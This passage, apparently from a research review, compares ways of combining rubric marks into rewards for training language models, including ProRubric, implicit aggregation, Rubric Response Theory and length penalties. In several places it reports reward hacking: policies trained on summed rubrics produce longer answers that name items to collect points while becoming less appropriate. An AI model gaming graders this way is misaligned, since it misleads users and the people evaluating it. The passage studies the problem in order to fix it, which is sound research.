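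Supervised training on data from the same collection gave the highest appropriateness score, 66.3. The model learned to imitate answers, each chosen from six candidates for its top rubric score. Its HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's (35.1 and 34.7 in the main comparison). But it did worse outside medicine, where the 8B version lost 12.0 points on GPQA-Diamond while ProRubric gained 7.1.

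This shows that the rubrics can help select good answers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adding up the marks. Choosing the best of six existing answers puts far less optimization pressure on a rubric than training a model for hundreds of updates to maximize the rubric score.

### Implicit aggregation in other fields

In medicine, implicit aggregation does as well as ProRubric without any rewriting, and with the 8B policy it scored slightly higher (47.6 against 45.8). This agrees with the original result in *Rubrics as Rewards*, where implicit aggregation also beat the sum.

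The other fields have no physicians' criteria, so DeepSeek marked 200 answers per field on four general criteria: whether an answer addresses the main request first, fits the user's situation, includes only useful material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. On this measure, the ordinary sum lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing.

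Across three runs in dialogue, implicit aggregation scored 5.1 to 5.9 points above the sum, close to ProRubric's average lead of 6.8. In science, implicit aggregation led by at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric led by an average of 7.5. Grouping the science criteria without rewriting them also helped little.

The researchers suggest that science criteria are harder to judge together because they require work such as deriving a threshold energy. Naming an item left the science reward unchanged in 195 of 300 edited answers. But the science rubrics also had about 7.5 criteria per question, compared with roughly 30 in the other fields, so the difference may come from the number of criteria as much as from the subject.

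### When one model writes the dimensions and judges the results

DeepSeek wrote ProRubric's dimensions and judged the results, so it may favour answers trained towards its own wording. It also judged blind comparisons between policies trained with ProRubric and with the ordinary sum, both limited to 2,048 tokens. Among pairs where the same answer won in both presentation orders, DeepSeek preferred ProRubric in 83% in medicine and 79% in science.

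Giving both policies the same limit doesn't make their answers equally long. At about four characters per token, the ordinary policy's medical answers would normally average around 2,900 tokens and ProRubric's around 2,450. The limit therefore probably cut off more of the ordinary policy's answers, which would have favoured ProRubric.

To test whether it matters which model writes the dimensions, the researchers had Doubao-lite write them instead of DeepSeek. Appropriateness was 38.1, compared with 39.8 in the matching run with DeepSeek's dimensions. One run isn't conclusive, but it suggests that ProRubric doesn't depend on DeepSeek's wording.

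GPT-5.6-luna provides a more independent check, because it had no part in writing the dimensions or in training:

| Medical training | Appropriateness, DeepSeek | Appropriateness, GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 33.7 |
| Ordinary sum | 26.0 | 14.4 |
| Grouped, original wording | 34.9 | 22.4 |
| Implicit aggregation | 36.7 | 21.6 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 20.3 |

Both judges score all three alternatives well above the ordinary sum, so that finding doesn't depend on using DeepSeek as the judge. The case for rewriting the criteria is weaker. ProRubric scores 1.9 points above the grouped original criteria with DeepSeek as the judge, and 2.1 points below them with GPT-5.6-luna. Differences this small could be noise, and they give no clear reason to prefer the more elaborate method in medicine.

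The judges also disagree about whether ProRubric's medical answers are better than the untrained model's. In blind comparisons, DeepSeek chose ProRubric's answer in 67% of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80%.

MedQA avoids the dispute because it is a medical exam with known answers. The untrained model scored 65.2%, the ordinary policy 62.6% and ProRubric 65.1%. ProRubric avoided nearly all of the ordinary policy's loss but didn't improve on the untrained model.

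### Treating criteria like exam questions

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a statistical model that testing specialists use for exams. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, estimates an answer's overall quality from its pattern of passes and failures. The chance that answer $i$ meets criterion $j$ is

$$P_{ij}=\Phi\big(a_j(z_i-b_j)\big)$$

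where $z_i$ is the answer's quality, $b_j$ the criterion's difficulty, and $a_j$ its discrimination, or how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. An answer whose quality equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. One unit above that, the chance is 84% if $a_j$ is 1 and 98% if it is 2.

A small network predicts the difficulty and discrimination from the text of the question and criterion, and training keeps adjusting these predictions as the policy changes. Once the judge has marked an answer, the method finds the quality that best explains the marks:

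$$\hat z_i=\arg\max_z\left[\sum_{j:\,\text{met}}\log P_{ij}(z)+\sum_{j:\,\text{unmet}}\log\big(1-P_{ij}(z)\big)-\frac{z^2}{2}\right]$$

The last term keeps the estimate near zero, the assumed average, unless the marks are strong evidence for another value. GRPO uses $\hat z_i$ as the reward.

Suppose a rubric has two criteria, both with discrimination 1, and the moderate one has difficulty 0 while the hard one has difficulty 2. An answer that meets only the moderate criterion scores about 0.43, and an answer that meets only the hard one scores about 0.62. An equally weighted sum would give both answers 0.5. If the difficulties are −2 and 0 instead, missing the very easy criterion lowers the score more than missing the moderate one.

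This reduces ties between answers, which gives GRPO more differences in reward to learn from. In groups of eight medical answers, the share of tied pairs fell from 5.8% to 3.6%.

Difficulty isn't the same as importance, though. The method ignores the points in the rubric, so a physician can't make the emergency call count for more by giving it ten points. If the policy rarely gets a critical decision right, the method may treat it as a hard criterion and deduct little for missing it. And because meeting another criterion always raises the reward, easy items can still compensate for a critical omission.

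With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, the method raised the average share of criteria met across four test sets from 73.4% under the ordinary sum to 75.1%, a gain of 1.7 points. Yazdani and colleagues trained each version only once, and with two other policies the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. They measured coverage but didn't test the answers on criteria like the physicians' consensus set or compare them without a rubric, so we don't know whether the method prevents the fall in appropriateness.

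The method can also reduce the marking needed by using only the criteria expected to reveal most about the current answers. Using half the criteria cut requests to the judge by 49% in medicine and science, and the average score stayed within 0.1 points of the ordinary sum with every criterion marked.

### Length penalties as a remedy

Rubric Response Theory produced shorter answers than the ordinary sum in all 12 combinations of policy and dataset, although its reward has no term for length. With Qwen3.5-2B, the typical answer grew by 22% during training, compared with 134% under the sum. Yazdani and colleagues don't establish why, but the result shows that changing how the marks are combined can limit growth in length without penalizing it directly.

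Rubric Response Theory doesn't protect against a judge that is biased towards length. In a simulation where the judge wrongly passed more criteria in longer answers, it distorted the training signal slightly more than counting the criteria met, and it did worse in all 19 settings tested. Developers therefore still need a judge that can detect when a long answer only appears to meet a criterion.

A length penalty alone may not fix the reward either, because it lowers the reward for each extra sentence without changing which content earns points. Naming an item takes only a few words, while explaining what it means for the patient takes several sentences. If the marks are summed, a penalty could therefore lead the policy to cut the explanation and keep the name.

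The effect of a length penalty also depends on its threshold. Every rubric-trained policy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* was already penalized for answers over 4,096 tokens, or roughly 16,000 characters. The ordinary policy's answers averaged well below that, so most of their growth in length probably went unpenalized.

Stricter penalties may still help alongside better aggregation. ProRubric's answers remain very long, and their appropriateness was highest when the KL penalty kept them short. Liu, Harrington and colleagues also brought answers back to nearly their original length without lowering the HealthBench score, though that score measures coverage. A direct test would train one model with the ordinary sum and another with ProRubric, both with a penalty that keeps answers near 3,000 characters, then have physicians compare the answers.
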